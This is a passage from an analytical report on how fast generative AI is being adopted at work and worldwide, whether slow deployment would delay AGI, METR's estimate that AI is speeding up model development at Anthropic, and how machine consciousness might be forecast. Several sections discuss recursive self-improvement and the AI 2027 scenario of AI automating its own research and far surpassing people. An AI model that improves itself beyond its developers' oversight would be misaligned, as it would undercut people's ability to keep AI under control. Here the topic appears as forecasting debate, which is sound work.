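Generative AI's lead over the PC at work depends on when the count starts. If it starts with the transformer in 2017, generative AI was almost nine years old in May 2026. About 37 percent of American workers used a computer in 1989, eight years after the IBM PC, so the lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8. Using AI also takes less commitment. A worker in 1984 usually needed an employer who had bought a machine, whereas anyone with a browser can try a chatbot for free.

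Counts of ChatGPT's users have the same problem. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, while AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says six. Facebook launched for Harvard students in 2004 and opened to the general public in 2006, which probably explains the difference. ChatGPT was faster by either measure, though it reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, and that roughly one in twelve of them paid.

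### How much depends on the question

Estimates of AI use at work in 2026 range from 13 percent to nearly 90 percent, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use.

The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, about 200,000 every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The consultancy Kent Applied tabulates the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Gallup polled 23,717 employees in February (Tech Newsday, 2026, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes two more sources, a McKinsey survey and the payment records of Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

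| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US employees | Daily use at work | 13% |
| Gallup | US employees | Use at work at least a few times a week | 28% |
| Gallup | US employees | Any use at work | 50% |
| Census Bureau, early October | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September | US businesses in Ramp's records | Paying for an AI product that month | 56% |
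| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is low largely because most businesses are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. McKinsey's figure is high partly because 36 percent of its respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) applies the Ramp figure to "all businesses", but Ramp's customers are not a random sample.

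The choice of survey can reverse a ranking of AI adoption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that the United States is ahead of Europe in surveys of workers but behind it in surveys of firms.

Changes in survey wording also make trends hard to follow. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18 percent. Joining the two series would make AI use appear to almost double within weeks. Under this second wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Because of an executive order issued in September,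 the Bureau began asking on October 19 about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and the first two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

Short dips in adoption can also be misleading. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data showing AI use at the largest companies falling from about 14 to 12 percent. Willison's update a year later showed that, under the broader question, use at companies with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October.

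The Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months, and the answers have been quite accurate. In the Census working paper, firms' answers from last winter implied that 22 percent would be using AI six months later, and 21 to 22 percent were between mid-May and late July. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 also matched the outcome by the end of June. Asking firms is probably a better way to predict adoption a few months ahead than any comparison with electricity.

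### Differences between countries

ChatGPT had users in nearly every country within days, so generative AI has an adoption lag of about zero, but the share of people using it still varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used it, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States. For the second quarter, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Microsoft averages of 28.8 percent for the Global North and 16.2 percent for the Global South, and the gap was widening.

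Microsoft's worldwide figure rose from 16.3 percent in late 2025 to 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 18.8 percent in the second. If it kept rising by 1 to 1.5 points a quarter, half the world's working-age people would be using generative AI between about 2031 and 2034, roughly 9 to 11 years after ChatGPT's release. Growth could easily speed up or slow down before then. Even so, "zero years" and "about ten years" are both reasonable answers to how long generative AI takes to spread.

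Microsoft's estimates are also much lower than some others. For the second quarter, they put American use at 33.0 percent, while Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey put it at 62 percent. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that Microsoft estimates how many people use selected AI websites and apps, and leaves out AI features inside other software. Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries without enough data, and its estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain.

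### Broad but shallow use at work

Bick, Blandin and Deming describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But among workers who did a given task, the share using AI for it reached 50 percent in fewer than 3 percent of tasks and never reached 70 percent.

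The same survey covers hours. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives these figures, and dividing by the share of weekly users shows how much of the growth came from new users:

| | Third quarter of 2024 (approx.) | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
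| Hours assisted, per weekly user | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Hours saved, per weekly user | 5.7% | 5.6% |

Most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. The average weekly user saved just over two hours of a 40-hour week in 2026, about the same as in 2024, although AI systems had become far more capable. Newcomers may use AI lightly and pull the average down, so experienced users could still have been improving. Workers with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks. OpenAI similarly reports that people send about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). The time savings are workers' own estimates, so they are approximate at best.

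AI's capabilities explain only part of how much people use it. Some researchers predict AI use from the content of a job. They predicted 61 percent use among medical secretaries, but the actual figure was 16.8 percent. The St. Louis Fed's researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors to explain the gap. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, AI use was 49 percent, about twice the predicted level.

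### The productivity J-curve

If a technology is useful, why might productivity statistics not show it? Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an answer in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argue that a general-purpose technology pays off only after firms reorganize around it, and that statisticians miss much of this investment because it produces nothing for sale. A simplified example shows how the error arises:

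1. A firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It buys AI tools and assigns five workers to clean up its data, train colleagues and rewrite procedures.
2. The other 95 workers produce 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. If the new procedures are worth what they cost, true productivity hasn't changed.
3. Once the reorganization is finished, all 100 workers go back to ordinary production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises from 95 to 110, or almost 16 percent, but the true gain is 10 percent.

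Measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, forming a J on a graph. Statistics understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later. The three economists estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017, decades after the PC arrived, would have been 15.9 percent higher if the official figures had counted the hidden investment in computer hardware and software.

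The theory's weakness is that disappointing statistics also fit a technology that isn't much use. To tell which explanation is right, we need evidence that firms are making the hidden investment. So far there is some evidence that individuals are making it, but not much that firms are. Bick, Blandin and Deming think their finding about experienced users reflects the time and effort it takes to learn to use AI, which is an investment of this kind. But in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If many firms were at the bottom of a J-curve, more executives should have noticed productivity falling. It seems more likely that most firms have barely started to reorganize.

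### Productivity and jobs so far

The time savings from AI rose by 0.6 percent of work hours in about seven quarters. If workers turned all the saved time into output, this would add roughly a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. US output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year over the long run, but the rate often changes by more than a point from one year to the next, so an effect of this size could be real and still be invisible in national statistics. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a point a year, which is also small compared with those yearly changes.

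In *AI’s Productivity Is Finally Hitting the Real Economy*, Tsipursky (2026) thinks AI's effect on productivity is already visible, because US businesses were producing more with almost the same number of workers. That is higher productivity, but the cause could be better equipment, a recovery in demand or AI.

Surveys have found little effect on jobs. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months:

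| Survey | Increased | Decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023–February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025–February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok calls this "so far, so good". AI use rose a great deal between the surveys, yet slightly fewer firms reported any change. But the earlier answers look unreliable, because 5.4 percent of firms reported a change when only about 5 percent were using AI. The question also counts firms instead of jobs, and might miss jobs that employers would have created without AI.

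Other data support this. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in the United States and Europe and found no clear evidence linking AI adoption to changes in employment. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that most firms in its region expected little or no change in staffing from AI in the next year. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

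### Two readings of the same figures

People who think AI is spreading at unprecedented speed can cite its use by 62 percent of American adults in three and a half years, while those who think it is an ordinary technology can cite its use in 6.3 percent of work hours. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, takes the second view in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026). He calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the world is in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion. His evidence is mostly personal experience from a few weeks off for his wedding. He also expects AI to be as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work within about 18 months.

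Both readings fit the data so far, since one is about breadth and the other about depth. The growth of assisted hours could eventually separate them. From 4.1 to 6.3 percent in seven quarters is about 28 percent a year, or 1.3 percentage points a year. These two descriptions of the same past lead to different futures:

| Middle of the year | Hours assisted if growth stays at 28% a year | Hours assisted if growth stays at 1.3 points a year |
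|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 17% | 11% |
| 2032 | 27% | 14% |

A survey could barely distinguish the slow reading from the fast one in 2028, but the difference should be obvious by 2030. Time saved per user might show sooner which is right. If it stays near 5.6 percent while AI systems keep improving, the bottleneck is probably how people and firms work, as the slow reading implies. If it climbs steeply, that would support the fast reading.

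Both measures can overlook tasks that AI takes over completely. Nobody spends working hours on those tasks any longer, so a survey of assisted hours could miss the largest changes. Researchers would also need to check whether firms that adopted AI early raise their productivity faster than similar firms that didn't. They would have to compare productivity growth instead of productivity levels, because Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms use AI more to begin with.

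### What fast uptake implies about the date of AGI

How quickly chatbots spread is evidence about L, the time from a working system to mass use. A developer with a billion users could offer them an AGI through the same app, and people in most countries might then have access within days. But if mass use means AGI doing a large share of paid work, it could still take many years.

Fast uptake is very weak evidence about A, the year when AGI first exists. It would be strong evidence only if it were much more likely when AGI is near than when it is far off. But chatbots spread quickly because they are cheap, easy to try and run over the existing internet, which would be true in either case. If uptake this fast had a 90 percent chance of happening given AGI by 2035, and an 80 percent chance otherwise, someone who started at 50 percent for AGI by 2035 should move only to 53 percent. Uptake might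 affect A indirectly by paying for research, but that depends on whether progress in capability is limited by deployment.

Slow adoption by firms doesn't show that AGI is far away either. In a Census Bureau survey, three quarters of American businesses hadn't used AI in the previous two weeks, but a laboratory could build an AGI while that was still true.

Depth of use is slightly more informative, but only when it is high. If AI did most cognitive work as well as people do, AGI as defined here would already exist. Low use doesn't settle whether AGI exists, because people may have reasons to avoid AI even for work it could do, as with the medical secretaries.

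## Judging whether slow adoption would delay AGI itself

So far, adoption history has helped to estimate only L, the delay between the first AGI and its mass use. It would also help to estimate A, the year when AGI first exists, if developers had to put weaker systems into wide use before they could build AGI. Slow adoption of those systems would then delay AGI itself, and the decades that electricity took to spread would be relevant to A.

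### The argument that capability waits for deployment

Most of this argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will probably transform the economy over decades, as other normal technologies such as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it.

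They distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. The three move at different speeds, and each has its own limits. Slides by Narayanan list some of these limits. Researchers cluster around popular ideas, products that can do a task may not do it reliably, and organizations have to change before they benefit much.

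Adoption is especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

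Slow adoption can delay capability when an AI system has to learn from real-world use. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many important jobs are more like driving than chess. Companies keep some of their knowledge secret and never write down much of the rest, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. Discoveries in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

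Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that each advance has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one, because products depend on methods, and methods can improve only with feedback from products in use.

The 2025 essay's argument didn't depend on this conclusion. Its claim was about L. It argued that AI's effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come from deployment. The claim about A is clearer in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote later that year with Nicholas Carlini and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers won't create "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything people can, in the laboratory. They say that building it will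 take a feedback loop with the real world, which will limit the pace.

They also regard AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, which makes the claim partly true by definition, because a system that nobody has deployed has no working environment in which to count as AGI. This report defines AGI as the ability to do most cognitive work. Under that definition, a system in a laboratory could qualify, and whether it would need real-world feedback first is an empirical question.

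### What slow transitions show about invention

Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, made a broader historical case for slow adoption in *Big tech transitions are slow*. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to power ships and trains. For a while, railroads even increased the use of horses, because trains carried goods over long distances but not to the farm or the front door. An 1860 agricultural census reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so Crawford's estimate of decades for AI continues a trend toward faster transitions.

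This history shows that transitions are slow, but it doesn't show that invention has to wait for adoption. The early steam engine fits that idea. Newcomen's engines burned so much fuel that they were worth running only where energy was cheap, such as at coal mines, and Watt then improved a machine that people were already using. But the internal combustion engine was developed even though steam plows never spread.

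### Five advances

A simple example shows how much depends on this. Suppose AGI is five advances away, and each one requires eight years of deployment before work on the next can begin. AGI then takes 5 × 8 = 40 years and arrives in 2066. If four of the advances need only six months of laboratory work each, the total is 4 × 0.5 + 8 = 10 years, and AGI arrives in 2036. Other assumptions give other totals:

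| Assumption | Years to AGI |
|---|---|
| All five advances need eight years of deployment, one after another | 40 |
| All five need deployment, but two years is enough for each | 10 |
| One needs eight years of deployment; four need six months in the laboratory | 10 |
| All five need eight years of deployment, but at the same time | 8 |
| All five need six months in the laboratory | 2.5 |

The 40-year total holds only if the advances come one after another. If AI systems can learn to handle legal disputes and run construction projects during the same eight years, the delays overlap. Each deployment must also be long, and adoption data may be the wrong way to estimate its length, because developers may learn what they need well before a technology is in mass use. Waymo's cars learned to drive in San Francisco while they were still a tiny fraction of the city's traffic. The length of past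 field trials would be a better guide to the eight-year figure than the time electricity took to reach most factories.

However, a single advance that needs deployment can account for most of the total time. In the third row it takes eight of the ten years, so even instant laboratory work would bring AGI forward by only two years.

### Automating research inside the laboratory

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the *AI 2027* team at AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the cautious ones. To use a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay for the software and hire people to install it. Doctors could consult ChatGPT without any of that, and in one study 76 percent had used it for clinical decisions.

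The adopters that most affect when AGI arrives are the AI companies themselves. They know how to use AI, face little regulation and can put a new model to work quickly. If each model helps them build a better one, the result is *recursive self-improvement*, which can happen entirely inside one company.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that this loop would run very fast. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but the transformer had been the dominant design for most of a decade. They cited a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They expected automation to play a gradually larger role in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, so the disagreement is about speed. It points out that exponential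 growth is continuous and can still be extremely fast.

Sarma and colleagues treat how fast AI improves and how fast it spreads as separate disputes. AI could improve rapidly inside laboratories while the economy changed slowly, and outsiders might see little of the progress until companies chose to release it. People who expect gradual gains usually think each advance will reach users before the next one comes, while those who expect rapid gains think laboratories could get far ahead of what users have. A third group expects hardware, data or a shortage of theoretical ideas to slow progress even if AI does all the research. Adoption history couldn't measure that delay, because it wouldn't depend on how fast people adopt technology.

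### Getting feedback without wide deployment

Even if AI systems need feedback, they might be able to get it without being widely used, most clearly in computer code and mathematics. Tests can check a program and proof-checking software can check a proof, so a model can practice millions of times without being deployed. According to Second Thoughts, some people who expect fast progress suggest that an AI that became extremely good at programming might develop general skills, such as planning and managing its own work, that would carry over to other jobs. Few jobs come with automatic tests, so a great deal depends on whether such skills transfer.

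The blogger theahura (2026) suggests in *AI is not a normal technology* that developers could pay people to be recorded at work, then train the next model on the recordings. This could capture much of the knowledge that companies never write down. But the recordings would only show people doing the job, and developers also need to know what happens when an AI does it differently and gets it wrong.

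AI systems might also learn to need less feedback. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so a twenty-year loop isn't inevitable. In its view, the argument for slow progress assumes that AI will never match, or at least never exceed, people's efficiency at learning from data. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a more efficient system could learn more from them.

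This reply is persuasive about learning, but companies also deploy self-driving cars to find out whether they are safe. Teenagers have years of experience of the physical world before their first lesson, and societies accept that they will crash more than other drivers. Serious crashes are so rare that it takes a very large number of miles to show that a car has fewer of them than human drivers do, however quickly it learned. Efficient learning could therefore make a system able to do a job sooner without making anyone confident of that ability much sooner.

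### Agents that do the work of integration

Crawford's examples were all machines that people had to fit into their work. A sufficiently capable AI agent might do the fitting itself, by studying how an office operates, connecting its software and learning the job. That would put it in a different reference class from new kinds of machines, which may take decades to enter the economy. It would be more like an educated immigrant, who can start work within months without the employer having to redesign the building. Replacing a worker with an AI system may also require much less reorganization than giving the worker an AI tool. Competition could speed adoption further. Second Thoughts notes that startups or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI first and then outcompete everyone else.

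Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In the Asterisk essay, they accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed within the next decade, because it would be better than people at moving to new tasks. But an agent that can take up any job as well as a new employee is already most of the way to AGI. Its ability to integrate itself would shorten L, the wait after A. This ability would bring A forward only if less capable agents had some of it too and could, for instance, cut the eight years of deployment in the example to two. Agents that still need people to check their work would save less time, because checking takes time.

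### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI can speed up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked for eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

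METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

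*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The result surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

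Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the conclusions count heavily against the claim that each advance must spread before the next can happen, since most of the AI use that mattered here took place inside one company.

The finding also shows that laboratories have bottlenecks of their own. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

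1. Capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If both had contributed equally before, methods now have to contribute three units of growth where they used to contribute one, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
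2. Better methods come from researchers' labor and from experiments, which also use computing power. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, progress rises with the square root of labor. Methods that improve two to three times as fast then require four to nine times as much labor.
3. The easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so the labor needed keeps growing. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for the present is about ten times.

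Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelve times, but such reports deserve some suspicion. In a METR trial with early-2025 coding tools, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

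If Cotra is roughly right, a tenfold gain in labor only doubles progress, because researchers still have to wait for computing power. Computing power costs money, so adoption has another way to affect A. In the equal-contribution case, a quarter of the faster growth comes directly from larger training runs, and experiments need more computing power as well. A collapse in demand for AI products could therefore slow research even if the models learned nothing from their users. Demand doesn't seem to be the constraint now, but it could become one if spending on computers keeps growing faster than sales.

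How much METR's finding matters to a forecast depends on how many of the five advances need deployment. If all five need only laboratory work, doubling the speed of research cuts the wait from 2.5 years to 1.25. If one needs eight years of deployment, the same doubling cuts the wait from 10 years to 9, and if all five need deployment, the wait stays the same.

### Fast progress in proofs, slow progress on the roads

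The assessment mostly concerned tasks with clear answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor already expected AI to do well on those. In the Asterisk essay, they and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI systems might match or beat experts on nearly all the leading tests by 2027 or 2028. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such scores show that AI can do the corresponding jobs, so high scores in 2026 are weak evidence against their view.

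Mathematics is stronger evidence. In the essay, both camps expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI systems are already proving famous conjectures, so both camps were too cautious, at least about mathematics. Proofs of open problems are also all or much of what mathematicians produce, so the objection that tests don't resemble real jobs is much weaker here.

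Software is a harder case to judge. In a 2026 comment on Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI does, Narayanan wrote that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off, and companies still need engineers. He thinks this is because AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people still do the essential, hard-to-define work between tasks. He expects the same in AI research, and warns that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Automation apparently has sped up progress at Anthropic, at least as measured by test scores. But people are still a bottleneck there, since by his account the chart's highest level of automation remained at zero.

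Change has been much slower in physical and regulated work, where driverless cars remain a small part of city traffic and privacy rules keep many medical secretaries from using AI. A February 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. Not all of these examples bear on when AGI will arrive, because a rule against using AI delays AGI only if it denies developers the experience they need to make the system good enough. Self-driving cars fit this condition better than any other example in the debate, because for most of two decades they couldn't drive well enough.

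AGI, as defined here, also has to do only *most* economically valuable cognitive work. If a third of that work could be learned only through years of careful use, AGI could still arrive before AI had learned any of that third. Strong AGI, which has to do virtually everything, would arrive only after those years of use. Part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from this difference in definitions.

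### The step on which the two sides differ

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that AI spreads gradually before strong AGI and that strong AGI would change the pattern. They disagree about whether AI that has automated much of its own research can acquire the remaining abilities needed for strong AGI inside the laboratory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it can't, because the obstacles lie outside the system and AI can't overcome them just by improving its own technical design. *AI 2027* holds that a sufficiently capable system would need little outside experience, or would find ways to get it quickly.

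Second Thoughts describes the dispute as partly a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The other part is a choice to keep people supervising AI and maintain other safety measures even when dropping them would be tempting. Adoption history can't settle the prediction, because no earlier technology did research on its own successor, but it can inform the choice somewhat by showing how regulators and companies have handled risky products.

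Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's findings make that exception more likely to apply, but they don't show that it already does, because a company can double its rate of progress on well-specified tasks and still be stuck on the others.

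Developers could test the disputed step directly. They could take a model trained mainly on problems with automatic feedback and compare its work with that of experienced people on jobs it has had no practice in. They could then let it do those jobs for a year, train it on the results and test it again. If most of the improvement came from the year of use, forecasters should add time for deployment to the date of AGI. If each new model did almost as well on its first day as the old one did after a year, they would have little reason to add any.

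## Applying the comparison to machine consciousness

The history of technology is much harder to apply to conscious machines than to AGI. Developers can test how well an AI system does a job by giving it the job, but nobody has a comparable way to test whether the system experiences anything.

### What the comparison is missing

The original argument adds a typical delay to the year of a breakthrough. To apply it to machine consciousness, forecasters would need to know which event counts as the breakthrough, how to tell when a machine has become conscious, and how long the delay was in similar cases.

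Forecasts of machine consciousness don't have a starting event to measure from. AlexNet and the transformer were clearly steps toward machines that do more kinds of work, but no one knows whether they were steps toward machines that feel anything. One of them may have been important if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, but if it depends on living tissue, nothing in the history of computing counts as a starting event.

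There is no agreed test for machine consciousness. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely people would be to recognize an AI system with subjective experience if someone developed one. The median answer in both groups was 60 percent. We know when the first atomic bomb exploded, but by these estimates the first conscious machine could easily go unrecognized.

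People have built machines that fly, calculate and translate, but as far as anyone knows, no artifact has ever become conscious, so forecasters have no past cases to use. This is a bigger problem than AGI's lack of precedent, because forecasters can at least treat AGI as a hard engineering project and look up how long such projects took. They can treat machine consciousness the same way only if it is possible to build a conscious machine and the engineers know what they are trying to build.

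The lack of a test for consciousness also rules out Davidson's method, which treats each year without AGI as evidence that AGI is hard. That method needs a count of failed years, which no one can provide if a conscious machine might already exist unnoticed. In Caviola and Saad's survey of 67 experts, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median estimate was a 4.5 percent chance that a computer with subjective experience would exist by 2025.

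The skeptics' defeat over machine intelligence is weak evidence that they will also lose the argument over machine consciousness. In The Technium (2026), Kevin Kelly writes that no one argues any longer that machines could never be smart, and that the argument has shifted to consciousness. The skeptics lost the earlier argument because people could watch machines solve problems, but no display of skill would settle the question of consciousness in the same way.

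### Why AGI and consciousness could arrive separately

AGI, as defined here, depends only on what work a system can do, but journalists sometimes confuse it with conscious machines. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, explains "artificial general intelligence" as "sentient machines". A sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad to it.

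The public and AI researchers give different answers to the separate question of whether the work requires experience. Most of the Americans surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The researchers considered the same list of abilities, and no majority of them thought experience was necessary for any one ability.

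Caviola and Saad asked their experts how likely it was that the first "digital mind", a computer system capable of subjective experience, would come before AGI. The median answer was 27.5 percent, with many answers close to zero and another group around 50 percent. The remaining 72.5 percent includes the possibility that no one ever creates a digital mind, so it isn't the chance that AGI comes first and a digital mind follows.

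Participants who expected AGI to come before machine consciousness pointed out that companies have much stronger incentives to build AGI, and that most valuable work doesn't seem to require experience. Some thought that AGI would make digital minds far easier to create. A few who expected the opposite order argued that having experiences may take less intelligence than AGI does. Mice, for example, probably feel pain but could not do office work. Others thought that general intelligence requires emotions, in which case AGI would be conscious and simpler systems might be too.

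The survey's definition also favored AGI arriving first, because it counted only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human. One participant expected many systems with fainter experiences to exist before any met this standard, so the same experts might have given earlier dates for the first machine with any experience.

According to another response, people expected digital minds to come before AGI until large language models appeared, and now expect the reverse. The participant wasn't sure this change was justified. People may have grown used to each new ability and concluded each time that consciousness must require something more. Even an accurate date for AGI would therefore not tell us whether the first conscious machine will come before it, after it, or never.

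### Being conscious and seeming conscious

*AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of whether people ascribe consciousness to it, which are easily confused. Adoption history is much better suited to the second question, because a belief can spread through a population and pollsters can measure how many people hold it, just as they measure how many people use a chatbot.

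The spread of the belief is poor evidence that it is true, for a reason set out in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026). When a person describes feeling lonely, the feeling is normally part of what causes the description. A language model learns from an enormous number of such descriptions, so it can produce a convincing new one whether or not it feels anything. What matters is how much more likely the description is if the model is conscious:

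strength of the evidence = P(description if conscious) / P(description if not conscious)

Suppose that, when asked, a conscious model would describe loneliness convincingly 95 percent of the time and a model without experiences would do so 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a convincing description should raise someone's probability that the model is conscious only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. Better training makes the descriptions more moving, but it also makes a model without experiences more likely to produce them.

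Quartz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company doesn't know whether its models are conscious, and that its latest model, when asked, put the probability that it is conscious at roughly 15 to 20 percent. A model trained on what people write about AI consciousness could produce a cautious number like that without having any way to tell whether it is conscious.

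*AI models as consciousness attributors* also describes an earlier survey on what makes a chatbot seem conscious. Expressing emotion and reflecting on its own thinking mattered more than appearing knowledgeable. However, the same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less. Companies can change such cues in a software update, so public belief in machine consciousness could rise or fall sharply without any change in whether the systems have experiences.

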